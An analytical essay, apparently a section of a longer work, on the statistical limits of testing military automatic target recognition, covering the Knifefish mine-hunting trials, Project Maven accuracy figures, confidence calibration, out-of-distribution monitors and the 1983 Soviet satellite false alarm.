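After 12 flawless missions, Knifefish's chance of failing a mission could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to missions like those near Boston. For unfamiliar seabeds, the number of areas tested matters more than the number of missions. If the Navy had picked two areas at random from everywhere it might search, and Knifefish had succeeded in both, it could still fail in up to 78% of areas, at the same confidence. Knifefish would need to succeed in 29 out of 29 randomly chosen areas to lower that bound to 10%.

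Hardware failures also ended two sorties early, and hardware and software faults delayed the analysis of data after recovery. Knifefish exceeded the Navy's threshold for availability, the share of time that equipment is ready for use, but fell short of the threshold for reliability. If both failed sorties were among the 12 missions, the upper bound on the chance of a hardware failure ending a mission early is 44%. Crews notice such a failure and can repeat the mission, but they have no such warning when the classifier misclassifies a mine as a rock.

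In August 2019, three months after the test, the Navy approved Knifefish for low-rate production. NAVSEA's *US Navy's Knifefish UUV Program Achieves Milestone C* (2019) describes the system as designed to find mines "in high-clutter environments", but the Boston test had provided no data on that ability. DOT&E finished its full, classified report the following January. The approval was not necessarily a mistake, because low-rate production gives testers equipment for later trials, but it came before anyone had shown that the classifier worked in new places.

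### Recognising mines on a different seabed

A classifier trained off Boston might well have struggled elsewhere. Guerneve and colleagues at SeeByte, a Scottish sonar-software company, report that recognition in side-scan images deteriorates quickly on complex seabeds. Marine growth and other strong textures can resemble mines or hide them. The US Navy described the same problem in 2023, when it invited companies to develop better software. According to Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, the existing software was developed for uniform seabeds with little marine life. In a published answer to a bidder who asked about future sensors, the Navy wrote that it had "no expectation for the algorithm to perform against datasets it was not trained on".

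Researchers have little data to fix this with. Gerg and Williams (2018) note in *Additional Representations for Improving Synthetic Aperture Sonar Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* that surveys record a lot of empty seabed and very few targets. *Sonar Image Datasets* (2025) lists a public side-scan collection for mine detection with only 1,170 images. Even if each image showed a different mine and a classifier recognised them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.26%.

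When new data are limited, a network can reuse what it has learned elsewhere. In *Transfer Learning with SAS-Image Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Underwater Target Classification*, Williams (2019) took networks trained to recognise mines and adapted them to unexploded shells and bombs, and to sonars with other frequencies and resolutions. The adapted networks outperformed ones trained from scratch on the new data alone. *Mine-JEPA* (2026) instead trained a network on 1,170 unlabelled sonar images before teaching it to classify mines. The network matched or beat DINOv3, a much larger model trained on ordinary photographs. However, this test used small patches of seabed, while a vehicle has to search whole scans.

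Testing at a location absent from the training data gives a much better idea of performance in the field than testing at a familiar one. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery Using Large Deep Neural Networks*, used sonar images from three locations, training on two and testing on the third, with each location serving as the test in turn. Among 14 networks, larger versions often did substantially better than smaller ones and never did worse. This helps in choosing a network, but three locations are too few to estimate how often one would fail at a fourth. One of the two measures also uses the threshold that scores best on the test data, and an operator at a new site would not know that threshold.

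Guerneve and colleagues propose measuring performance during the mission itself:

1. The software estimates the height of the seabed from the sonar image and places a 3D model of a mine on it at a random position.
2. It simulates the echo and shadow that the mine would produce, and a neural network makes the result look like a real recording.
3. The recognition software searches the altered image, and the program notes whether it finds the mine.
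4. After many repetitions, the program averages the results into a map of detection probability.

The process takes between half a second and a minute for an image made from 1,000 pulses, so it can run on board. In a simulated mission, the vehicle used the map to choose difficult areas and return to them. The map depends on the direction of travel, because ripples or rocks may hide a mine from only one side. Guerneve and colleagues therefore recommend two passes at right angles.

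This could have supplied some of the missing evidence on Knifefish, since it needs no real mines in the new area. But it only measures how well the software finds simulated mines, and radar researchers have found that simulated test images can make recognition look better than it is. It also can't measure how well the software finds types of mine for which engineers have no 3D model. Placing a few dummy mines on the seabed there would show whether the map is roughly right.

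### What became of Knifefish, and of the ships it was meant for

General Dynamics later received $72.8 million to upgrade the first five Knifefish systems, with two vehicles each, to a version called Block I, intended to dive deeper and cope with more complex surroundings, according to Shephard Media's *USN awards Knifefish retrofit to General Dynamics*. In fiscal 2023 the Navy still planned to add Block I to the mine-hunting equipment of its littoral combat ships, according to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*. The Navy removed it from that equipment in fiscal 2024, and DOT&E's report for that year gives no reason. The vehicles may still be in service, since *Obstacles remain regarding broader use of UUVs by U.S. military* (Camargos Pereira, 2026) describes the Navy as currently using them.

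The package went to sea without Knifefish. The littoral combat ships that carry it have aluminium hulls and must stay outside a minefield, so they send in helicopters and uncrewed boats. In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy certified that ships with this package, together with other mine-clearing forces, could replace the old wooden minesweepers in the Middle East.

According to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* article in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Navy ran no operational tests of the package that year and had not supplied enough data to determine its effectiveness. The missing data concern two helicopter-borne systems, a laser for finding mines near the surface and a device for destroying them. The Navy fielded both in fiscal 2016 without the usual operational test. It has since provided some data from their use in the fleet, but not enough to judge them, and the programme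 office has told DOT&E that it does not intend to run the tests still needed.

This lack of evidence does not show that the package fails, but most of the individual findings that exist are poor. DOT&E rates the package's uncrewed minesweeping boat as not operationally suitable, and an earlier test found it available only 29% of the time, according to Military Times (2026). Ethan Connell, an analyst at George Mason University, told the outlet that the package's detection systems had both overcounted and undercounted mines in clear water off California. Mike Sparks, a retired captain who once commanded a minesweeper, expected the new technology to succeed. The Navy's top officer, Admiral Caudle, called it a very good package a few weeks after DOT&E's report, according to Navy Times (2026).

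### Retraining in days

While testing of the ships stalled, the Navy sped up updates to its recognition software. In 2022 it began Project AMMO with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon. Five companies supplied tools that monitor a recognition model in use, collect new data, retrain the model and load it back onto underwater vehicles. DIU's *Arize Ai — AMMO* says the aim is to let the Defense Department validate and redeploy models quickly as conditions and enemy tactics change. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that at an exercise in autumn 2023 the Navy cut update time from six months to a few days, a 97% reduction.

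Officials later told gCaptain, a shipping news site, that the Navy could send new models to vehicles when they surfaced, instead of taking the vehicles out of the water. They also said the software let the Navy use ten fewer sailors on missions that were now two days shorter. These figures measure time and staffing, not how many mines the updated models find or miss.

In April 2026, while the Navy was searching the Strait of Hormuz for Iranian mines, it awarded one of the five companies, Domino Data Lab, a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand the project. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Domino's chief operating officer claimed that, with its software, vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. The Navy did not immediately comment. *How US used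 Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz mines* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that underwater vehicles with high-resolution sonar searched the strait for four months, but does not mention AMMO.

There is a strong case for fast retraining, because seabeds differ and an enemy can lay a new type of mine at any time. A model that is not updated for six months may miss mines during that time that a retrained one would find. Alex Campbell of DIU illustrated how seabeds differ by comparing the Red Sea with the waters off Hawaii, in a quotation published by Latent AI, another of the project's suppliers.

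However, each retrained model needs testing again. Training a network on a new seabed can make it worse on old ones, which is why the Navy's 2023 request asked for software that could learn in the field "without affecting prior performance". To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 5% of mines, testers need it to find 59 out of 59. Testing weekly updates with fresh mines each time would take more than 3,000 mines a year.

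Testers can avoid most of this burden by running each new model on a library of sonar images from every seabed surveyed so far. This takes only hours and would show whether the model has become worse at anything it used to do well. The library cannot represent a seabed that nobody has surveyed, and if developers see the results every week, they will gradually tune their models to the library. Testers could cover part of that gap by inserting simulated mines into new images, then placing a few dozen dummy mines on the actual seabed. Speed is a poor reason to skip these checks, because even with a delay of several days, the whole update would take far less than six months.

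Sailors also review images from the vehicles. If they look only at contacts the model has flagged, they can remove false alarms but will never see the mines it missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged images would help, although mines are so rare that most samples would contain none.

The Strait of Hormuz is an example of how low the miss rate has to be. According to Stephen N R's article, the International Maritime Organization said in June 2026 that about 80 mines had been laid in key shipping lanes, though only one sighting had been confirmed. If there were 80, a search with 99% clearance would still have a 55% chance of leaving at least one behind. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 99.94% clearance, and demonstrating that directly would require about 4,700 test mines without a miss.

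Three independent passes that each find 91.4% of mines would reach the same clearance, and testers could demonstrate that rate for a single pass with only 34 mines found in a row. But it is difficult to make the passes independent. In November 2026 the Navy ordered 82 more Lionfish, small underwater vehicles that can hunt mines, for a total of 175, according to El Cronista's *Navy orders 82 more uncrewed Lionfish submarine vehicles for mine warfare* (2026). If three vehicles run the same recognition model, all three can miss a type of mine that the model does not recognise.

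## Aerial imagery: a target recogniser that was wrong and confident

A crew could use a recognition model's confidence scores to detect an unfamiliar type of mine only if the scores dropped whenever something unfamiliar appeared. In a test that a US Air Force general described in December 2021, the scores stayed around 90% even though about three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

### One set of remarks

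Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on an experimental target recogniser described by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. Developers first gave the program data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. They then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90%. He was more worried by the confidence than by the low accuracy, and blamed the training data for both.

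Very little else is public. Defense One's article doesn't name the programme or the type of sensor, give the number of images, or explain how confidence was measured. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) repeated the story in a news digest. Years later, Air Force Times wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One had reported only a test.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders can't tell which change caused the failure. The angle is a plausible cause, since radar recognisers also lose much of their accuracy at angles missing from their training data.

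The missing sample size matters less. If the testers had used only 20 images and the program had got five right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from 9% to 49%, still far below 90%. A couple of dozen labelled images would therefore have been enough to expose the problem, once somebody thought to test the new view. In a large mixed test with few overhead images, the problem could easily have gone unnoticed, just as failures in woodland barely affect the total score on the ATRNet-STAR radar images.

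The obvious fix is more varied training data. Developers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but Defense One points out that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are much harder to get.

### Accuracy figures for Project Maven

More figures are available for Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later extended to satellite images and other data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the imagery work in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The figures come from officials' remarks and journalists' reporting, and they don't all measure the same thing.

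A week into Maven's first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. Both figures could be correct, because software can find most of the targets even when most of its detections are false.

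In 2021 an Army officer reported results from a test of software and analysts, part of work that relied heavily on Maven. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the software alone had a precision of 44% and analysts alone about 85%. When the software showed analysts where to look, their precision exceeded 95% and they finished in about an hour instead of more than five.

Bad weather and new terrain sharply reduce Maven's accuracy. Soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven does so about 60% of the time and only 30% in snow, according to Bloomberg figures repeated by The Kyiv Independent. Air Force Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, and puts the accuracy in bad weather or poor visibility below 30%. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate dropped from 70% in Afghanistan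 to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. Snow and tanks with missing turrets caused trouble in Ukraine.

"Accuracy" may mean detection probability in one account and precision in another, so these numbers don't establish a trend from 80% down to 60%. The drops from 60% to 30% and from 70% to 30% are more informative, since each pair probably uses a single measure.

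The false-alarm rate may be the most useful figure for an analyst. Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, the 700 square kilometres that analysts had to search in the Army's test would yield 7,000 false detections.

Officials have mostly talked about the speed of newer versions. NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, said in 2025 that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80% (Defense One, 2025). In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, an NGA official calls this kind of speed the best measure of how good a year the agency has had. Speed is valuable against moving targets, but it doesn't measure how many detections are correct.

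NGA also began accrediting imagery models in 2024, evaluating how each programme develops and tests its model (NGA, 2024). The agency has accredited two models, one of them in Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Outsiders can't easily check what the accreditation achieved, because Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years.

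Attempts to put the software on weapons have been less encouraging. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the Pentagon is developing. Developers retrained Maven's algorithms on images of Chinese ships, and the new versions sometimes recognised a destroyer. Ukrainian experience is similar. The director of one drone company told Military Times, in an article that Air Force Times carried, that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets, because they are camouflaged.

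### Correcting the confidence scores

If a recogniser is going to be wrong this often, its users need to know when. A classifier's final layer produces one number *z* for each class, called a logit, and the *softmax* function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

Most programs use the largest probability as the confidence score. In a review of earlier work, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues note in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) that this score is often poorly calibrated in modern networks.

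Testers usually measure this mismatch with the *expected calibration error*. They sort labelled answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving larger bands more weight. Suppose one band has 800 answers with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and another has 200 answers with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. The error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 6 percentage points. If the average confidence in the Air Force test was 90%, the error would have been about 65 points.

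This measure is an average, so rare failures barely affect it. Ten wrong answers given with 99% confidence, out of 10,000, can change it by only about 0.1 points.

*Temperature scaling* is a simple correction in which developers divide every logit by the same number *T* before applying the softmax. They choose the *T* that makes the correct answers most probable on a set of labelled images kept out of training. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, the top probability is 94%. With *T* = 2, the logits become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the top probability falls to 74%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the program gives the same answers with lower confidence scores.

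The correction depends on the images used to choose *T*. A temperature that suits oblique views of missiles may be far too low for overhead views. Choosing a better one requires labelled overhead images, and developers who had those would do better to retrain the model on them. Also, if a program chooses between two classes, its top probability can't fall below 50%, so no temperature could lower its confidence to match an accuracy of 25%. Capelli and colleagues add that calibration can work poorly when data are scarce, and can harm a classifier that was already well calibrated.

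### Comparing several networks

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that developers train separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting points. The program averages their answers and treats disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. If three networks give "truck" probabilities of 95%, 90% and 25%, the average is 70%, and the spread suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer. If all three give about 70%, the image is more likely to be ambiguous.

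*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) suggests that disagreement between networks can be a strong signal. The researchers, most of them at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained 50 networks on simulated radar images, changing only the random starting point. Accuracy ranged from 70% to 87% on real images from a familiar angle, and from 10.5% to 95.6% on real images from a much steeper angle. The best and worst networks must have disagreed on most of the steep images, so an ensemble containing both would have given plenty of warning, though the researchers did not test one.

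The range also shows that testing a single network can mislead. Developers who had trained only the best one might have concluded that the new angle was not a problem.

Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. The members learn from the same images, so they can all learn the same shortcut, as the radar networks did when they learned to recognise vehicles by the ground around them. If no member was trained on images of a certain type of missile launcher, they may all classify it as a truck.

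### Detecting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detectors try to recognise an unfamiliar input directly. Rainey and colleagues tested one that uses a network's *latent space*, the list of numbers (256 in this case) that its second-to-last layer produces for each image. Images that the network treats as similar have similar lists. The detector works as follows:

1. Run a large set of familiar images through the network, record the list for each, and scale every list to the same length.
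2. For each familiar image, measure the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others.
3. Choose a threshold that 99% of these distances fall below.
4. Flag a new image if its distance to the nearest familiar image exceeds the threshold.

By design, this flags about 1% of familiar images. The experiment tested whether the flagged images were the ones the network got wrong.

The training images came from the SAMPLE set, which covers ten vehicle types. Rainey and colleagues used 806 simulated images from elevation angles of 13.5° to 16.5° and added heavy random noise during training. Networks trained without the noise classified 11–26% of the real images correctly in a preliminary check, compared with 73–92% for networks trained with it. The researchers used some of the real test images to choose the noise level, so the results for real images at the familiar angle slightly overstate performance.

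They then examined four of the 50 networks in detail. The table compares A, which had the lowest accuracy in the preliminary check, with D, which had the highest.

| Test images | A: flagged | A: correct | D: flagged | D: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.6% | 95.7% | 1.6% | 96.1% |
| Simulated, without noise | 66.2% | 98.4% | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| Real, about 13.5–17.5° | 30.2% | 69.0% | 32.1% | 87.2% |
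| Real, about 30° | 87.7% | 26.3% | 95.6% | 80.7% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| Pure noise | 100% | – | 100% | – |

The detector handled photographs and pure noise well, but a military radar is unlikely to produce either. It flagged most of the clean simulated images, although both networks classified them very well. At 30° it flagged nearly every image for both networks, while A was right about a quarter of the time and D about four-fifths. Rejecting every image flagged for D would have discarded 87 correct answers to stop 22 wrong ones.

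The errors it let through are a bigger concern. Network A misclassified 417 of the 1,345 real images from the familiar angle, and 223 of those misclassified images passed as normal. At 30°, only 14 of 114 images passed, but the network misclassified nine of those 14.

Across all 50 networks, the share of images that passed was significantly correlated with accuracy only for real images at the familiar angle, where the correlation was a modest 0.36. At 30° it was 0.02. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is not a good substitute for measuring whether a network still works. The steep-angle set is small and contains only two of the ten vehicle types, and all the networks share one design, so other detectors might do better. The researchers mention reaching a similar conclusion with a different method based on the latent space.

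There are many alternatives. Capelli and colleagues compare activity in several layers of a network with the typical pattern for the class the network has chosen. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, use a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by removing noise, and check whether the model's output changes consistently when they flip or rotate the input. They report that the method separates targets from background well in radar images. But that test treated the targets themselves as the unfamiliar inputs, so it didn't measure whether the method can detect that a recogniser has misidentified a target.

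### Withholding doubtful answers

Any of these scores can be used for *abstention*, in which the program gives no answer if the score is below a chosen level and passes the image to a person. Testers report the share of images that the program answers (its coverage) and the error rate among those answers. Raising the level should reduce both.

For example, if Network A abstained on every flagged image at the familiar angle, it would classify 70% of the real images, and its accuracy would rise from 69% to 76%. At 30° it would classify only 12%, and its accuracy would rise from 26% to 36%. People would have to handle the other 88%, and nearly two-thirds of the network's remaining answers would still be wrong.

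Kulkarni and Reddy (2026), in *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets*, studied abstention with simulated car radar. They trained an ensemble of three networks to estimate the directions of two vehicles close together, at distances of 10 to 75 metres. For the unfamiliar cases, they put the vehicles at 80 metres with a weak signal, and also distorted some of the signals.

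The ensemble's risk score stayed near 10° up to a coverage of about 45%, compared with about 8° on familiar data, and then rose steeply. The ensemble's stated uncertainty also rose, to as much as 80° from a normal range of 4° to 10°, so it did give a warning on the hardest cases. The improvement in accuracy is harder to judge because the risk score combines the actual error with the stated uncertainty, and either can raise it.

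Kulkarni and Reddy compared the ensemble with a single network trained to estimate its own uncertainty. The ensemble had about half the average risk on familiar data (9.2° against 17.9°), but slightly more on unfamiliar data (37.3° against 33.5°). A test on familiar data alone would have shown only the ensemble's advantage.

Letting a recogniser abstain when its confidence is low can't stop errors it makes with high confidence. If most scores in the Air Force test were close to 90%, a cut-off of 80% would have let nearly all the wrong answers through. A cut-off of 95% would have blocked most of the right answers as well as most of the wrong ones.

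### Conformal prediction and the rare class

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, such as "truck or tank", and guarantees how often the set contains the correct answer. Suppose developers have 999 labelled images that they didn't use for training, and want the set to contain it 99% of the time.

1. For each of the 999 images, they calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. A high score means a bad mistake.
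2. They sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as the limit. With *n* images and an allowed error rate *α*, the position in the list is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
3. For a new image, the program calculates the same score for every class and reports all the classes at or below the limit.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The set includes the true class if that score is among the lowest 990, which has a 99% chance of happening. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve, and the model doesn't even have to be good, although a bad model will produce sets too large to be useful.

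However, the 99% is an average over all images. Suppose an aircraft photographs 10,000 vehicles, of which 9,900 are trucks and 100 are missile launchers. If every set contains "truck" and none contains "launcher", then 9,900 of the 10,000 sets contain the correct label, so coverage is exactly 99% even though the system missed every launcher.

The procedure can produce this result even if the developers make no mistakes. If nine of their 999 images show launchers, and the model gives all nine almost no chance of being launchers, those images have the nine highest scores. The limit, which is the 990th smallest score, then comes from an image of a truck and falls just below the launchers' scores.

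Developers can prevent this by calculating a separate limit for each class, so that launchers have their own guarantee. But for 99% coverage they need at least 99 images of launchers. With fewer, the position in step 2 lies beyond the end of the list, and they can keep the guarantee only by including "launcher" in every set. If 1% of vehicles are launchers, finding 99 of them takes about 9,900 labelled images. For 99.9% coverage, developers need 999 launchers and about 100,000 images.

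Separate limits don't help with a change of angle or sensor, because their proof assumes that new images come from the same source as the old ones. They also can't help with a type of vehicle missing from the list of classes, since no prediction set can contain it. Rouzoumka and colleagues mention iDECODe, which uses conformal prediction to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The guarantee in such a detector limits how often familiar images raise a false alarm, but not how many unfamiliar images go undetected.

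### Monitors and their own rare failures

A *run-time monitor* is a program that checks each input or answer while a system is in use, and hands doubtful cases to a person or a simpler method. An attractive argument for adding one is that if a recogniser makes an error in one image in 1,000 and the monitor catches 99% of those errors, only one image in 100,000 produces an uncaught error. Under the rule of three, showing such a low rate directly would take 300,000 images without a failure. Testing the parts separately seems to need far less data, with 3,000 images without a failure for the recogniser and 300 errors, all caught, for the monitor.

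At one error per 1,000 images, testers need about 300,000 images to find the 300 errors, so the saving disappears. They can produce errors faster by adding artificial fog or showing the recogniser unfamiliar vehicles, but this only tests how well the monitor catches artificial errors, and natural ones may be harder to catch.

The monitor may also fail on the same images as the recogniser, because the detector that Rainey and colleagues tested uses the recogniser's internal numbers. If training has left a network insensitive to whatever makes a new vehicle different, the vehicle will land among familiar ones in the latent space, and the detector will pass it. With network A, the detector missed 53% of the errors on real images at the familiar angle. At that miss rate, a monitor would reduce an error rate of one in 1,000 only to about one in 1,900.

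Monitors are more convincing when they use information from outside the image. An aircraft's computer has data on which sensor is in use and the angle at which it is pointing. A rule that compares these with the training data, like the library check that Shaya proposed for radar, would have stopped the recogniser in the Air Force test before it gave an answer. Testers can check such a rule at every angle in an afternoon. The rule would not catch errors caused by camouflage or a new type of launcher, so a learned detector could still be worth adding for those, as long as nobody relies on it to catch 99% of errors.

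False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If the monitor in the first example also flags 1% of correct answers, about ten out of eleven flags will be false, and whoever checks them may start to dismiss them.

### What operators do with the scores

There is little public evidence on whether military operators heed confidence scores. The Army's 2021 test shows that analysts can correct a poor recogniser. They exceeded 95% with the help of software whose own precision was 44%, so they must have rejected many of its suggestions. But they had about an hour for the search, and the published account doesn't mention whether they saw confidence scores.

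Other accounts suggest that people check less as the pace rises. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media (2026), large language models have raised the number of targets that the Maven system can process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and Manson told the outlet that the ability to verify them is quietly eroding. These are anecdotes, and the officer may have been accepting correct detections. An experiment could provide better evidence by giving groups of analysts the same images with accurate, inflated or no scores, and counting how many wrong detections each group accepts.

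Using the scores would help only if they were accurate. In the Air Force test, an operator who trusted the 90% figure and accepted every answer would have been wrong about three times out of four.

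## Infrared missile warning: false alarms in a system that almost never sees a real attack

Officers who watch for a nuclear missile attack have never seen one, whereas analysts who check aerial images see real targets every day. Every attack alarm the officers have received has therefore been false, but they still have to take the next one seriously and may have only minutes to respond. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), the time is so short that the procedures have to be almost automatic, which leaves little chance to notice an error.

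### How infrared sensors detect a missile

A rocket engine's exhaust contains hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, which radiate strongly at infrared wavelengths of about 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb those wavelengths, so most of the sunlight reflected at them by the ground and low clouds never reaches space. A satellite sensor that records only these wavelengths therefore shows a missile's plume as bright against a dark Earth. The air also hides the plume until the missile has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, for a sensor using the shorter wavelength, or 30 to 40 kilometres, for one using the longer. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimate that this delays detection by about one minute in a flight lasting 25 to 30 minutes.

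The United States began launching the Defense Support Program satellites around 1970. Each satellite spun once every ten seconds, sweeping a line of about 6,000 detectors across the visible face of the Earth.

1. Each detector measured the infrared light from squares of ground roughly one kilometre wide.
2. A digital filter removed the part of the signal that varied slowly across the scene.
3. The satellite compared the remainder with a fixed threshold and sent everything above it to the ground.
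4. Software compared each bright square with the same square ten seconds earlier and later. A missile has usually moved to another square by then, while most natural bright spots have hardly moved, so the software discarded those.

The last step is essential because there are so many squares. One sweep covers more than 200 million of them, and a day's sweeps cover nearly two trillion. With a false-alarm probability of one in a million per square, the threshold alone would let through over 200 false signals every ten seconds. To limit false launch reports to one in 1,000 days, the whole chain would need a false-alarm probability of about 5 × 10^−16 per square.

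Satellites record the background all the time, so engineers have plenty of data on false alarms. For attacks, they have to rely on substitutes, such as test launches and smaller wars. American satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq launched in the 1991 Gulf War. That is good evidence that they can detect single missiles, but it doesn't show how they would handle hundreds at once.

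Some aircraft carry infrared sensors to detect missiles fired at them. A shoulder-launched missile that starts four kilometres away and averages 500 metres a second arrives in eight seconds, so the aircraft has to release flares or aim a laser at the missile almost immediately. The test for movement that satellites use would be a mistake here, because a missile on a collision course stays at nearly the same bearing. Brightness is a better clue, since the plume looks four times as bright each time the distance halves.

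Testers can't fire live missiles at a crewed aircraft, so the Pentagon's Center for Countermeasures uses portable simulators that imitate a missile's signature. The center supported more than 25 tests of aircraft and vehicle protection in fiscal 2025, according to DOT&E. It also launched shoulder-fired missiles by remote control to test a new sensor on the F-35 fighter. Measuring false alarms instead requires many hours of flying over fires, factories and sunlit water.

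### The alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union's first early-warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), entered service in December 1982. They watched American missile fields at a grazing angle from up to 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. From there, a rising missile appeared against black space, and sunlight reflected from the ground had to pass through a lot of air, which absorbed some of it.

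Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko's software reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes it had reported five launches and raised its warning to "missile attack". Soviet engineers had written the software's rules by hand, and it used no machine learning.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite command centre south of Moscow. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the fullest recent account of the incident. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. Operators also saw no launch in the picture from the satellite's sensors. Ground radars could not help yet, because a missile from Montana would stay below their horizon for about half its flight.

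Petrov reported the alarm as false. Besides relying on the picture, he thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, believed the Americans would not start a war with so few missiles, and knew the new system had a reputation for false alarms. His argument about the number of missiles was sensible, but it depended partly on luck. If more clouds had caught the light and the software had reported 200 launches, the same argument would have supported treating the alarm as real.

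A high-level commission later found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. Forden and colleagues offer a likely physical explanation. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the equinox the Sun, the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the satellite could line up so that high clouds acted like mirrors. High clouds also have less air above them to absorb the light. The designers had chosen a grazing angle to suppress reflected sunlight, but in this alignment that angle greatly increased it for a short time.

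A simulation that assumed clouds scatter light evenly would never have produced the alarm, however long it ran. A test on real data could have produced it only if the data came from the right week of the year and hour of the day, with high clouds over the right part of Montana.

The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup. It viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so the same reflection could not dazzle both satellites at once. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such events. They had useful data for this because Soviet satellites sent nearly all their measurements to the ground, while American satellites discarded about 99.5% of theirs in orbit.

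Podvig considers the danger in the Petrov incident "somewhat exaggerated", although many accounts say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The first alarm apparently reached the General Staff automatically, as others had before it, and nothing indicates that the staff considered acting on it. At most, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Podvig acknowledges that the Soviet records are fragmentary, so the lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch, which would remove the wait for explosions.

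### Confirmation by a second sensor

Requiring a report from a second kind of sensor that works on a different physical principle is a less extreme way to confirm an alarm than waiting for explosions. This practice is often called *dual phenomenology*. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars later detect the missile. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo.

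Suppose each of two sensors has a 10^−3 probability of raising a false alarm on a given day. If the alarms are independent, the probability that both occur on the same day is 10^−3 × 10^−3, or 10^−6. If a shared cause, such as a fault in a computer that handles both sensors' data, also triggers both alarms with a probability of 10^−4 per day, the probability of a double false alarm rises to about 1.01 × 10^−4, roughly 100 times higher.

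| Source of the false alarm | Probability per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10^−3 | 2.7 years |
| Two independent sensors | 10^−6 | 2,700 years |
| Two sensors with a shared cause | about 10^−4 | 27 years |

The shared cause matters even more if operators accept only alarms within ten minutes of each other. Independent false alarms then agree with a probability of about 1.4 × 10^−8 per day, while a fault that triggers both sensors at once still has a probability of 10^−4, about 7,000 times higher. Neither better sensors nor a third sensor connected to the same computer would reduce the probability of that fault.

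Counting joint false alarms is too slow a way to find out how common shared causes are. Under the rule of three, testers would need 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a joint false alarm to show that the daily probability is below 10^−4. Engineers therefore have to trace each signal's path and look for anything the paths share.

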